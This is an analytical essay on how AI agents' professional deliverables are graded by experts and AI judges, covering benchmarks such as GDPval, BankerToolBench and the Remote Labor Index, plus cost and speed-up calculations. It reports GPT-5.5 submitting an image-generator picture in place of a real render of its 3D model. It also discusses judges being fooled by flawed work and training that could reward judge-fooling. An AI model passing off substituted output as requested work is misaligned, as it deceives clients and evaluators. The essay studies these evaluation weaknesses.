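For the sales director's forecast, an expert might write a rubric that gives ten points if the regional figures add up to the total, eight if the growth rates are linked to the sales records, five if the memo explains the March trade fair and one for the company logo. The AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met in the agent's files, and the score is the share of points earned. The expert writes the rubric once, and the judge can apply it to any number of agents without comparing their work to a human's deliverable.

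*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) did this for questions in finance and law, with over 1,100 tasks and 19,000 criteria. According to Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, 182 professionals helped design the test, and each task has 10 to 30 criteria with weights from −10 to +10. Negative weights penalise harmful advice. OpenAI's model o4-mini applies the rubrics, and it agreed with experts 80.2% of the time, compared with 79.6% between two experts. But PRBench grades written answers, which a judge can read from start to finish.

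Spreadsheets and slides are harder to grade. If software converts a workbook to text before the judge sees it, the text may contain only the results of the formulas. From those alone, a judge couldn't tell that the sales director's forecast counts returned goods as sales. For BankerToolBench, Lau and colleagues therefore built Gandalf, an AI agent that inspects the files itself. For each criterion, it chooses which files to open and which calculations to run, then gives a verdict with its reasons and evidence. Gandalf agreed with bankers on 88.2% of criteria, while bankers agreed with each other on 84.6%.

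Gandalf's developers later tested it on a larger set of human verdicts in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Two bankers independently judged 2,464 criteria from 24 BankerToolBench tasks, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements and corrected mistakes. With the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf graded all 24 tasks for $9.81, or about 41 cents per task.

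| Judge | What each verdict is about | Judge and experts | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval's grader | Which of two deliverables is better | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| PRBench's o4-mini | One criterion for a written answer | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Gandalf, BankerToolBench | One criterion for a set of files | 88.2% | 84.6% |
| Gandalf, larger test | One criterion for a set of files | 90.8%, with the reviewer's final verdicts | 92.1% |

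The percentages don't show which judge is best, because the questions differ in difficulty and in how often graders would agree by chance. In the larger test, 66.3% of the criteria were met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 66.3% of the time.

Gandalf's 90.8% looks close to the bankers' 92.1%, but two bankers disagree whenever either of them makes a mistake that the other doesn't. Suppose that each banker is right with probability $a$ and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

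$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.921 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 0.96$$

A single banker would then be wrong on about 4% of criteria, while Gandalf was wrong on 9.2%. The bankers' true error rate is higher if they tend to make the same mistakes. Still, a judge's agreement rate can be close to that of two experts even when the judge makes twice as many errors as either of them.

Gandalf misjudged 4.8% of criteria about whether a figure matched its source, 15.4% of those about tracing values between sheets or files, and 16.1% of those about visual presentation. Dücker and colleagues also tested AutoRubric, a judge that reads the record of the agent's actions but doesn't open the finished files. It misjudged 11.1% of criteria overall and 17.0% of those about visual presentation, so access to the files gave Gandalf almost no advantage in judging how they looked.

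### Why accurate criteria don't settle the verdict

The tasks in the larger test have a median of 104 criteria. With an error rate of 9.2%, Gandalf gets about ten of them wrong on a typical task. An average score can survive this, because wrongly marking one criterion as met partly makes up for wrongly marking another as unmet. But mistakes matter much more if a deliverable has to meet every criterion to pass. Suppose a judge wrongly fails just 1% of the criteria that a file meets, independently of each other. A flawless file would then pass all 104 with a probability of only

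$$0.99^{104} \approx 0.35$$

Even a judge that made no mistakes would need a rule for turning its marks into an overall verdict. In one example from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to find in a medical document which disease subtype goes with a certain gene mutation and how to recognise it. Its answer met 90.9% of the criteria but failed because the rule required it to meet all of them.

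Gandalf's 88.2% applies only to single criteria, and bankers agree much more on those than on whether to send a file. It is therefore no evidence that Gandalf would identify the files a banker would send. To test that, researchers would need to compare Gandalf's total scores with bankers' verdicts on whole files.

A judge may also lack the information it needs to find a serious error. In AA-Briefcase, where agents have to find their own context, the judge checking the rubric sees the submitted files but not the sources they cite, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The judge's instructions are to check whether citations are present, specific and properly written. An invented sales figure could therefore pass if it had a properly written citation to a real spreadsheet.

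Artificial Analysis deals with this problem in its version of a legal test by the company Harvey. One AI model lists claims in the deliverable that the case documents contradict or don't support, and another tries to rebut each objection. If a serious invented claim remains, the task scores zero, however many criteria the deliverable met. Artificial Analysis adopted this rule after Harvey found that invented content was a main reason experts preferred one thorough answer to another. The rule is closer to how a client would judge the work, since one invented quotation can make a legal memo unusable.

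### The Remote Labor Index's test of its own judge

The Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI judge could replace human evaluators on the Remote Labor Index. The judge was an agent that opened the AI's and the professional's deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client would and decided whether the client would accept the AI's work. The Center calibrated the judge on work by four earlier agents: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Humans had accepted 3.3% of that work overall, so the Center adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share.

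It then applied the judge, with the same threshold, to two newer models. The project counts below are calculated from the percentages and the total of 240 projects.

| | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the judge | Judge's rate divided by humans' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents combined | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | 2.3 |

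The judge accepted 43 of the GPT-5.5 projects and humans accepted 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances (65%) were wrong by the human standard. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of 45 (56%) were wrong. The Center for AI Safety tried other reasonable thresholds and found similar overestimates.

The calibration failed because the judge's error rate changed. The judge accepted only about 3% of all the earlier agents' projects, so it can have accepted at most about 3.4% of the ones that humans rejected. On GPT-5.5's work, it accepted at least 28 of the 225 projects that humans rejected, or 12.4%. The newer models' failures were evidently much harder for it to recognise. Recalibrating on GPT-5.5 would correct the rate for that model, but the rate could change again with the next one, and checking would again require human grades.

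One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can miss a failure. The client wanted a floor plan of an apartment and realistic renders of its redesigned bathroom. A render is a picture that software calculates from a 3D model, so it should show the room as designed. GPT-5.5's 3D model was a crude, misshapen block without surface textures. Instead of rendering it, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator.

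Someone who looks only at the picture will probably be impressed. A judge can discover the substitution only by opening the 3D model in the right program, viewing it from the same angle as the picture and noticing that the two don't match. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI judges often fail at this because they are bad at operating such programs, which is also why AI workers have trouble making good 3D models. The Center doesn't give the judge's verdict on this project, so the example only illustrates its explanation.

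The AI critic that sent files back for repair in the newer runs may also have contributed. It may have removed only the faults that AI models detect, which would make the work look better to an AI judge than to a person. The Center could test this by having the judge grade the same models' work produced with and without the critic.

The judge got the acceptance rate wrong but was better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Like the humans, it put both new models well above the earlier ones and Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5, but it separated those two by only two projects, while the humans separated them by five. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge can track relative progress but can't replace humans in measuring how much work AI can do. A company deciding whether to give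 an agent a job needs an accurate acceptance rate.

### GDPval-AA: GDPval's tasks without its experts

GDPval-AA, the version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis, is built around relative progress. It uses the 220 public tasks but drops both the expert graders and the human deliverables. Grading works as follows:

1. Each model attempts every task in the same scaffold, called Stirrup, with up to 250 turns.
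2. Software converts the submitted files into text and images.
3. One of three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) gets the task, its reference files and two models' submissions, labelled A and B at random. It decides which submission is better or declares a tie. Gemini grades all tasks with audio or video.
4. A statistical model of the Bradley-Terry type turns the verdicts into Elo scores, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600.

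A score of 1600 therefore means only that a model does about as well as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In late September 2026, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had a score of 1646. On the usual 400-point scale, its expected result against DeepSeek is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-46/400}} \approx 57\%$$

with ties counted as half a win. Both models could lose to the professional on nearly every task, or beat the professional on nearly every task, and still have these scores. To convert them into win rates against humans, Artificial Analysis would have to enter the professionals' files in the comparisons as another competitor. Even then, the result would show what AI judges prefer, which may differ from the experts' verdicts.

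The ranking is probably more reliable than any such conversion. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy when the correct answers are known. This reduces the worry that pairwise judges mainly reward style. However, many GDPval deliverables have no single correct answer, and a judge can miss a wrong formula more easily than a wrong answer to a short question.

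Using three judges reduces the influence of any one company's model, but if each judge favours its own company's models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have an advantage in some of their comparisons that DeepSeek never gets. Artificial Analysis checked for self-preference in the panel for Harvey's legal test and found little. But none of the three models in that panel grades GDPval-AA, and they marked individual criteria, which probably leaves less room for favouritism than choosing between two whole files.

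### What changes when grades train the model

A wrong grade distorts an evaluation score. When developers use grades to choose a model's training examples, wrong grades also affect how the model works afterwards. WorkFactory uses grades this way, although its judge played only a small part in the selection.

Zeng and colleagues used AI models to write the tasks, which cover 612 occupations, and to find or create the files for them. GLM-5.3, the teacher model, attempted every task. They then trained three smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family to imitate the teacher's recorded steps through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict what the teacher did next. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the model earns no reward for its own attempts.

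Simple programs removed attempts that repeated themselves or produced no substantial file, but they didn't check whether the work was correct. An AI judge compared GLM-5.3's deliverable with one from a weaker DeepSeek model, but only for the 5% of tasks with the longest attempts. Zeng and colleagues dropped any of these tasks that GLM-5.3 failed to win within four attempts.

Repeated attempts give flawed work more chances to get through. As an illustration, suppose that the teacher can't do a task properly and that each flawed attempt has a 12% chance of fooling the judge, close to the minimum rate for GPT-5.5's rejected freelance projects. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is

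$$1 - 0.88^4 \approx 40\%$$

The model would then learn from the attempt that fooled the judge. WorkFactory's actual rate is unknown and would affect only the few tasks that the judge checked.

WorkPilot-35B-A3B, one of the three trained models, has the best-documented gain. Its official GDPval-AA score before training was 879, and Zeng and colleagues estimate its score after training at 1565. They made this estimate by having Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview compare the trained model's files with those of GLM-5.3 and the weaker DeepSeek model. They also tested the method on three models that had played no part in developing it, and their estimates differed from the official scores by 19 points on average. The gain of 686 points is therefore far too large to be an estimation error. It implies that the AI judge would prefer the trained model's work to the untrained model's about 98% of the time.

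Several results suggest that much of this improvement is real. The model's failure rate when running code fell from 16.0% to 6.3%, and that measure doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Its scores also rose on three other tests of office work, including an increase from 28.9 to 62.4 on JobBench. Zeng and colleagues ran those tests in a different scaffold and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they needed a judge.

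Other parts of the gain may be specific to GDPval-AA. The teacher did 94,077 of the training tasks in Stirrup, so the model had a lot of practice with the test's own tools. AI judges also already rate the teacher, GLM-5.3, highly, and if they overrate its way of presenting work, they will probably overrate its student too. The gain is good evidence that the model improved, but the comparisons behind its score of 1565 included no human professional's files, so they don't show how often an expert would choose the model's work over a professional's. GDPval's experts could measure that by grading files from before and after training.

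Reinforcement learning would give the judge much more influence, because every attempt that fools it would earn a reward. Zeng and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for future work, and Dücker and colleagues didn't test whether more accurate judges produce better-trained agents. Some judges have instructions that guard against simple tricks. Artificial Analysis tells the judges in its legal test to ignore any request in a deliverable to change a verdict, and Zeng and colleagues tell theirs that a submission's claim to be correct is not proof. These instructions may help against persuasive notes, but a judge would still have to open the 3D model to discover that the bathroom picture was fake.

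## From a grade to time, money and consequences

The sales director can't work out from a win rate how much time or money an agent would save her, whether experts or an AI judge did the grading. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, it reported that the model produced GDPval deliverables at more than 11 times the speed of experts and for less than 1% of the cost. That comparison leaves out the time someone spends checking the file and redoing the work if it isn't good enough. In an appendix to the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues include both for earlier models, and most of the advantage disappears.

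### Try once, then fix it

Patwardhan and colleagues imagine a professional who gives a task to the model, reviews the result and does the whole job herself if she isn't satisfied. They need four quantities, given here for GPT-5:

- $H$, the time the professional needs to do the task: 404 minutes on average
- $R$, the time she needs to review the model's file: 109 minutes
- $M$, the time the model takes: about 4.5 minutes
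- $w$, the model's win rate: 39%

She spends $M + R$ on every task. In the share $1 - w$ of cases where the model's file loses, she also spends $H$. The expected time is therefore

$$E[T] = M + R + (1-w)H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

The professional would need 404 minutes working alone. Using GPT-5 makes her 1.12 times as fast when review and repair are counted, and leaving them out would give 404/4.5, or 90 times as fast. At median wages, her work costs $361 and the review $86, while GPT-5 costs less than a dollar. With review and repair, the expected cost is about $307, which lowers the cost by a factor of 1.18. Without them, the factor would be 474.

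The model saves time only if $E[T]$ is less than $H$, which means

$$w > \frac{M+R}{H} = \frac{113.5}{404} \approx 28\%$$

GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would slow the professional to 0.87 times her normal speed, and o4-mini, with a win rate of 29.1%, would raise it to only 1.02 times. Even a model that won every comparison would make her only 3.6 times as fast, because she would still review every file.

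Speeding up the model hardly matters compared with raising its win-or-tie rate. GPT-5.2 is slower than GPT-5, taking up to 37 minutes per task at 11 times an expert's speed. But if the human times stayed the same, its win-or-tie rate of 70.9% would give a speed-up of about 1.5.

That last figure depends on counting ties as successes. Patwardhan and colleagues define $w$ as the share of comparisons the model wins, but their 39.0% for GPT-5 is closer to the win-or-tie rate OpenAI later published (38.8%) than to its share of clear wins (35.5%). GPT-5 rarely tied, so counting only clear wins lowers its speed-up only from 1.12 to 1.08. GPT-5.2 tied much more often, so the same change would lower its speed-up from about 1.5 to 1.2.

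### Trying again

The professional could also ask the model for another attempt before doing the work herself. She makes a second attempt with probability $1-w$, a third with probability $(1-w)^2$, and so on. If she gives up after $n$ attempts, the expected time is

$$E[T_n] = (M+R)\,\frac{1-(1-w)^n}{w} + (1-w)^n H$$

As $n$ grows, the last term approaches zero and the expected time approaches $(M+R)/w$, which is 291 minutes for GPT-5. The published speed-up of 1.39 is based on this limit, so it applies to someone who never gives up. She would need 2.6 attempts on average, and more than five for about 8% of tasks.

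The formula gives every attempt the same chance of success and the same review time. Patwardhan and colleagues consider this too harsh on the model, because a professional would improve the request after each failure and get faster at reviewing. But it may also be too generous, since a model that fails a task once may be likely to fail it again.

Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of this in *Joules-to-GDP*. They ran the open model GLM 5.2 four times on each of GDPval's 220 public tasks and had an AI judge compare the results with a professional's work. The model won or tied on about 58% of tasks. Two attempts at the same task both succeeded or both failed 78% of the time, compared with the 51% expected if attempts were independent. If success came first in half of the remaining cases, a second attempt succeeded after a failed one only about 27% of the time.

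A retry adds another $M + R$, so it has to clear the same 28% threshold as the first attempt. With GPT-5's times, simply running GLM 5.2 again would therefore save nothing. But the model got no feedback between attempts, so a retry might do better if a professional explained what was wrong.

### Whether the inputs are right

The speed-up of 1.12 is close enough to 1 that small changes in the assumptions matter. The table shows the speed-up recalculated with one assumption changed at a time.

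| Changed assumption | Speed-up with GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.12 |
| The task really takes a professional 300 minutes | 1.01 |
| Losses are concentrated in long tasks | 1.03 |
| The professional's own work needs the same review | 1.20 |
| The user accepts any usable file | 2.2 |

$H$ is based on the professionals' own estimates, while software recorded $R$. If the professionals overestimated how long their work takes, the true saving is smaller, and it nearly disappears if $H$ is 300 minutes instead of 404.

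The calculation also multiplies the average loss rate by the average task length, although GPT-5 does worse on longer tasks. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and the model wins 50% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it wins 28%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the professional now spends an average of 280 minutes per task redoing work instead of 246, because the tasks she has to redo tend to be the longer ones.

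Other omissions favour the human. Someone usually checks a professional's work too, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that they don't include that time. If every human file also needed 109 minutes of review, including the files the professional makes after the model fails, the speed-up would rise to 1.20.

The review time could be too high or too low. It comes from graders who were comparing at least two files, so reading a single one might be quicker. But they had the professional's finished work next to the model's, so they could easily notice a missing section. The sales director would have no such comparison unless she had already paid an analyst for a forecast, so her review might take longer.

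### The files that lost

Of the changes in the table, accepting any usable file has the largest effect. The original calculation treats every losing file as worthless, but the experts who re-rated GPT-5's losses most often called them "acceptable but subpar" and found only about 29% unfit for use. About 3% were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's file was better than the human's, roughly as expected given how often graders disagree.

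GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, so if 29% of those files were unusable, the professional would have to redo only about 18% of all tasks. Her expected time would fall to about 185 minutes, and the speed-up would be 2.2. This assumes that she accepts work weaker than her own and that all the winning files are usable. An employer who wants work as good as a professional's should use the lower speed-up.

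In practice, people also repair files. If the director's forecast lacks a paragraph on the March trade fair, she will add it in ten minutes instead of starting again. The formula leaves out such repairs, so it probably understates the saving for files with small, visible faults. It also assumes that winning files need no editing, which overstates the saving.

### How large a loss would cancel the saving

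Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Let $c$ be the chance that a harmful file gets through review and someone uses it, and $L$ the resulting loss. The expected cost per task is then

$$E[C] = M_C + R_C + (1-w)H_C + cL$$

where the subscript $C$ marks the dollar cost of each step. For GPT-5, the first three terms come to $307, which is $54 less than the professional's $361. The saving disappears when $cL$ reaches $54.

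If 3% of GPT-5's losing files are catastrophic, that is about 1.8% of all its files, or one in 55. How many of them get past review depends on the reviewer. The miss rates below are invented for illustration.

| Catastrophic files the reviewer misses | How often someone uses one | Loss that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Once in 5,500 tasks | About $300,000 |
| 10% | Once in 550 tasks | About $30,000 |
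| 50% | Once in 110 tasks | About $6,000 |

A loss of $30,000 is quite possible for a company that orders stock from a sales forecast, but hard to imagine for a concierge planning a guest's weekend. The same win rate can therefore mean a saving in one occupation and an expected loss in another, and an average over 44 occupations can't show which occupations would save money and which would lose it.

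Professionals make disastrous mistakes too, so $c$ should count only the additional risk from using the model. GDPval has no estimate of the human rate, because the experts re-rated only the model's files. They also re-rated only files that had lost, so the 3% leaves out any winning file with a dangerous error that the graders had overlooked.

### Dollars earned and autoflation

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues define an agent's "dollars earned" as the total cost of the human versions of the projects it passed. An agent that passed every project would earn $143,991.

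Manus, the best agent at launch, passed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the maximum, because the projects it passed were worth less than average. Ranking agents by earnings can also change their order. GPT-5 earned $1,180 from four projects, while Grok 4 earned $858 from five.

Nobody paid the agents the $1,720, and the figure leaves out the cost of producing and checking the work. At the average of $2.34 per attempt, 240 attempts cost about $560. Somebody also has to find the six good deliverables among the 240. If each check takes 11.4 minutes, the average for the evaluations, and the checker earns $22 an hour, checking would cost about another $1,000. That would leave about $160 of the $1,720.

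"Autoflation" is the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing the whole set of projects. For each project, Mazeika and colleagues take the cheapest method that works:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min\big(\text{cost}(H),\ \min_j \text{cost}(AI_j)\big)}{\sum \text{cost}(H)}$$

Here $\text{cost}(H)$ is the human's price and $\text{cost}(AI_j)$ is the cost of agent $j$, which is infinite if the agent fails. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an agent can complete only the $200 one, for $3. The set then costs $803 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 19.7%.

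Autoflation is the saving for a buyer who knows in advance which agent will succeed at which project. A real buyer would also pay for failed attempts and for checking the work. Adding another agent to the test can raise autoflation but never lower it, even if that agent is worse overall than the others, because one lucky success is enough to reduce a project's price. A wrongly accepted deliverable also counts as a saving.

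Even with perfect grading, a project's price doesn't measure the value of using the work. A client normally pays only if she expects to gain more than the price, but the actual gain may be much higher or zero. An analyst's $361 forecast is worth far more than $361 if it stops the company from ordering $20,000 of stock it can't sell, but nothing if the board ignores it.

The price also depends on why the buyer wants the work. Mazeika and colleagues wanted examples for a test, so they paid far less for copies of finished work than the original clients had paid to have a floor plan or an advertisement made for them.

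Past prices also become less informative as AI improves. If agents can make an acceptable logo for $3, few clients will keep paying $200 for one, so crediting an agent with $200 for a logo would greatly overstate the work's current market value.

### When the professional already uses AI

An agent's value also depends on what the employer would otherwise do. Zeinali and colleagues tested this with two human versions of the GDPval tasks, one by an expert working without AI and the other by a different expert using Claude in a chat window.

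One study measured how much value AI systems produce per joule. Like GDPval, it valued a task at the expert's time multiplied by the median wage. An agent earned the full value if an AI judge decided that it had won or tied, and nothing if it lost. The study then subtracted the cost of running the agent and divided the result by the energy the agent used.

Compared with experts working alone, GLM 5.2 produced $74.19 of value per task at a cost of $1.92 and saved 1.64 hours. It used 0.43 megajoules, about as much energy as four hours of laptop use, so its net value was $168 per megajoule. That figure was 70% lower when the comparison was with experts who used AI. The assisted experts worked about 23% faster, so there was less time to save, and GLM 5.2 matched their work only about half as often.

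Part of that fall may come from the judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which may be biased toward AI-assisted writing. It agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, too few to rule out such a bias. The drop in the time saved is easier to trust in principle, although different people made the two versions, and some may have been faster workers.

Zeinali and colleagues write that winning such a comparison "does not establish absolute task quality or realized economic savings". Their calculation excludes expert review, coordination and liability. Review alone could reverse the result. GLM 5.2 saved 98 minutes per task compared with unassisted experts, but GDPval's average review takes 109 minutes. In dollars, the net value of about $72 is less than the $86 cost of a review. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different expert times and weight the occupations differently, but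 it shows that review can eliminate a large calculated saving.

### Timing people at work

Researchers can time people as they work with AI instead of estimating review and repair time from a formula. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, did this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced professionals graded it at least 5 out of 7.

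People with AI earned $1.79 a minute, compared with $0.73 for those without it. About half of the gain came from working faster and half from better grades. These amounts depend on the experiment's pay rules (without the bonus, the gain would be $0.56 a minute instead of $1.06), so they don't measure what the work would be worth to a client. Still, the measured time includes all the time participants spent checking and correcting the AI's answers, which is an advantage over GDPval's formula.

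The gains depended heavily on the kind of task. On analysis and writing, which Merali calls non-agentic, AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute. On tasks that required several steps with other tools, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.34 a minute, which could easily be due to chance. Participants had only a text chat with limited access to tools, so the result shows that a chatbot's advice helped little with such tasks in this experiment. It is little evidence about agents that can open the spreadsheet themselves.

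Merali also had experts grade what the models produced alone on the non-agentic tasks. The best models scored above 6 out of 7, while people using AI averaged about 4.35, regardless of how good their model was. People improved the work of weaker models but made the work of the strongest ones worse.

This is a problem for any calculation that assumes a human reviewer makes the result safer or better. With a strong model, the review could take extra time and lower the grade. However, participants lost money for every extra minute and had little reason to improve work beyond a grade of 5. The graders may also have missed errors in the models' fluent answers, or marked down corrections that made a text less polished. A reviewer who must defend the forecast to the board has stronger reasons to get it right than the participants did.

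### Savings on paper and savings at work

Estimates for whole occupations are further removed from results. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to simulate workers doing their tasks with a chatbot and to estimate the time saved at each step. It concludes that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of US occupations. But Anthropic's data show little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings.

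Workers may not have discovered these uses yet, or the simulation may be too optimistic. Wan and colleagues identify privacy rules and companies' own software systems as the main obstacles, apart from tasks a chatbot can't do at all, such as physical work. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on either those rules or those systems. Wan and colleagues also warn that the estimated time savings won't necessarily lead to higher productivity or job losses.

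Even a measured time saving may only move the work to someone else. Since 2025, people have used "workslop" to mean AI work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to find its faults. Suppose the sales director skips the 109-minute review and sends the agent's forecast straight to eight board members. If each spends 20 minutes trying to work out why the memo and the workbook disagree, the board loses 160 minutes, but a study that timed only the director would show a saving of 109 minutes.

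Researchers can survey recipients about how much time they spend on such repairs, but people may misremember, or blame AI for a colleague's careless work. Neither surveys nor timed experiments would show whether the stock sold. Patwardhan, Mazeika, Zeinali, Merali and their colleagues all base their measures of value on a grade, and none reports what happened when a client used a graded file.

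## Whether finished work tracks outcomes better than rated replies

Without records of what clients did with graded files, nobody can directly check whether grades predict the value of outcomes better than ratings of single replies do. The case for grading deliverables therefore depends on an argument about how grades come to reflect a job's value, and on studies that compare people's ratings with other measures of success.

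### Four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The request fixes what the client wants.
2. The value of the help lies in the file.
3. An expert who examines the file can see that value.
4. Averaging several experts' verdicts preserves it.

If all four were true, a high average grade would mean high outcome value. Each has exceptions, some easier to fix than others.

How fully a request specifies what the client wants depends on who is asking. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used 74 web tasks that could be scored against fixed requirements. An AI model played users of different ages, incomes and habits, who asked for the same things in their own words. One simulated user wanted to hire a freelancer but insisted on confirming a fixed price before anything was sent. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the user rated it 5 out of 5. The checker for the fixed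 requirements recorded a failure because the original instruction was to send the offer. When agents met every requirement of the original task, the simulated users gave the top rating 62.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% when the agent received the original wording.

This objection applies less to GDPval, because its requests come from experienced professionals, who leave out much less than these users did. But that also means the grade measures only how well an agent carries out a good request.

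The second premise fails if two agents deliver identical workbooks but only one tells the sales director that 40 orders had no date, so it had to guess their months. That agent helped her more, because she now knows which orders to check. The best reply is to treat the covering message as part of the deliverable. The prompt Patwardhan and colleagues used to improve GPT-5's files already includes an instruction to mention in that message any part of the task the model couldn't do. But this reply doesn't cover help she gets during the work, such as a question that makes her notice a problem in her own records.

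Hidden errors are the obvious exception to the third premise, but experts can also misjudge a file's value because they don't know the client. Suppose the director's board rejects any forecast that doesn't show last year's figures. An analyst from another company wouldn't notice if they were missing. A grader who misses such things can still be more accurate than someone who rates the agent's messages without opening the workbook. This supports grading files over rating replies, but not the stronger claim that grades measure outcomes.

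A win rate is a poor measure of outcomes when mistakes differ in size. Suppose nine of an agent's forecasts each save the company $500 more than an analyst's would, and the tenth leaves it with $20,000 of unsold stock. The agent's win rate is 90%, even if graders catch the bad forecast, but the company has lost $15,500 overall. Votes on replies have the same defect. Graders can partly correct it by recording how bad each failure is, as GDPval's experts did for a sample of GPT-5's losses.

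The exceptions show that a grade is not equivalent to outcome value, but grades may still track it more closely than reply ratings do.

### Three jobs judged both ways

Suppose the sales director uses an agent on three occasions.

Suppose an agent is preparing a sales workbook for a user. It answers quickly, thanks her for her comments and sends cheerful updates. She would give every message a high rating, but the workbook counts returned goods as sales.

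On the second, the agent writes after ten minutes that two regional managers' records contradict each other and that it can't continue until she finds out who is right. She has to make two phone calls she had hoped to avoid and would rate that message poorly, but the finished forecast is correct.

On the third, she wants a forecast to decide whether to order 5,000 extra units. The agent reads the supplier's contract and finds that the price is fixed until the end of next month, when she will have the actual sales figures. It suggests waiting, and she agrees, so she no longer needs a forecast.

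| | Ratings of the replies | Grade of the deliverable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant messages, wrong workbook | High | Low, if the grader finds the formula | Surplus stock |
| Awkward question, correct workbook | Low for the question | High | A well-founded order |
| Advice to wait, no workbook | Probably high | Failure, because there is no file | A better decision next month |

Grading the deliverable gives the better answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the last. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't give an agent credit for advising the client to drop a request, because every task comes with a finished human deliverable, so the right response is always to make something. They could include some requests that a good professional would talk the client out of, and have experts judge the agent's reasons.

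Raters can judge clarifying questions more fairly without grading a whole deliverable. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a method for short conversations in which annotators see where each candidate reply leads before they choose. They prefer a clarifying question to a direct answer only if the final answer matches what they had in mind, and a tie goes to the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly. Annotators still judge single replies, but only after seeing the results. Some of the advantage of grading deliverables may therefore come from waiting until the result is known.

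Rewarding every question would be a mistake, though. Li and colleagues found that only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. When they forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average task completion did not improve, going from 0.434 to 0.421.

### Studies that measured both ratings and results

An early study of programmers found that their reactions to AI suggestions could be a poor guide to how much the suggestions helped. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve coding problems. Each participant worked either without AI or with one of seven models, which suggested code as the participant typed or answered questions in a chat window.

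Programmers accepted 5% of the suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and 9% of those from the smaller CodeLlama-7b. Yet compared with people without AI, who averaged 400 seconds per task, people using the larger model through suggestions or chat took 64 seconds less, and people using the smaller model took 10 seconds more. Participants' comments suggest that the larger model's suggestions often didn't fit the surrounding code and that its chat replies were slow.

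These differences are suggestive at best, since both the gap in acceptance and the larger model's time saving could be due to chance. Of the three models that suggested code, GPT-3.5 had the highest acceptance rate (15%) and saved the most time, so the two measures agreed on the best model. Mozannar and colleagues also tracked whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later. Code from CodeLlama-34b survived more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which fits the time savings better than the acceptance rates do, so a later judgement again seems to have been more informative than an immediate one.

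A more recent experiment shows that judging a whole session isn't enough if the judge can't see the result. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers of an airline or a shop on 165 tasks, with an agent based on GPT-5.2. After each conversation, the customer said whether the agent had completed the task, and a program compared the company's database with the expected result.

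Customers judged 70.6% of the sessions that failed this check to be successful, compared with about 67% of those that passed. They judged the other 33% of passing sessions to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their verdicts were therefore almost no help in telling whether the database was right, which is understandable since they saw only the conversation.

The database check is also imperfect. It accepts only one exact result, so it can fail a different but valid solution. An agent can also pass by correctly refusing a request that company policy forbids, which leaves the customer without what they asked for. The participants were playing a role, so none of them later discovered that a real refund hadn't arrived. The study is good evidence that satisfaction and the database check measure different things, but weaker evidence that the customers were wrong.

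Li and colleagues come closer to testing whether seeing the result helps, because their simulated users judged the work twice. In 800 runs where the agent failed a task such as sending an email or booking a stay, the users believed the task was done 56% of the time at delivery, but only 27% of the time once they saw what had changed on the website. Some of that 27% may have been right, because they had asked the agent to stop before the final step.

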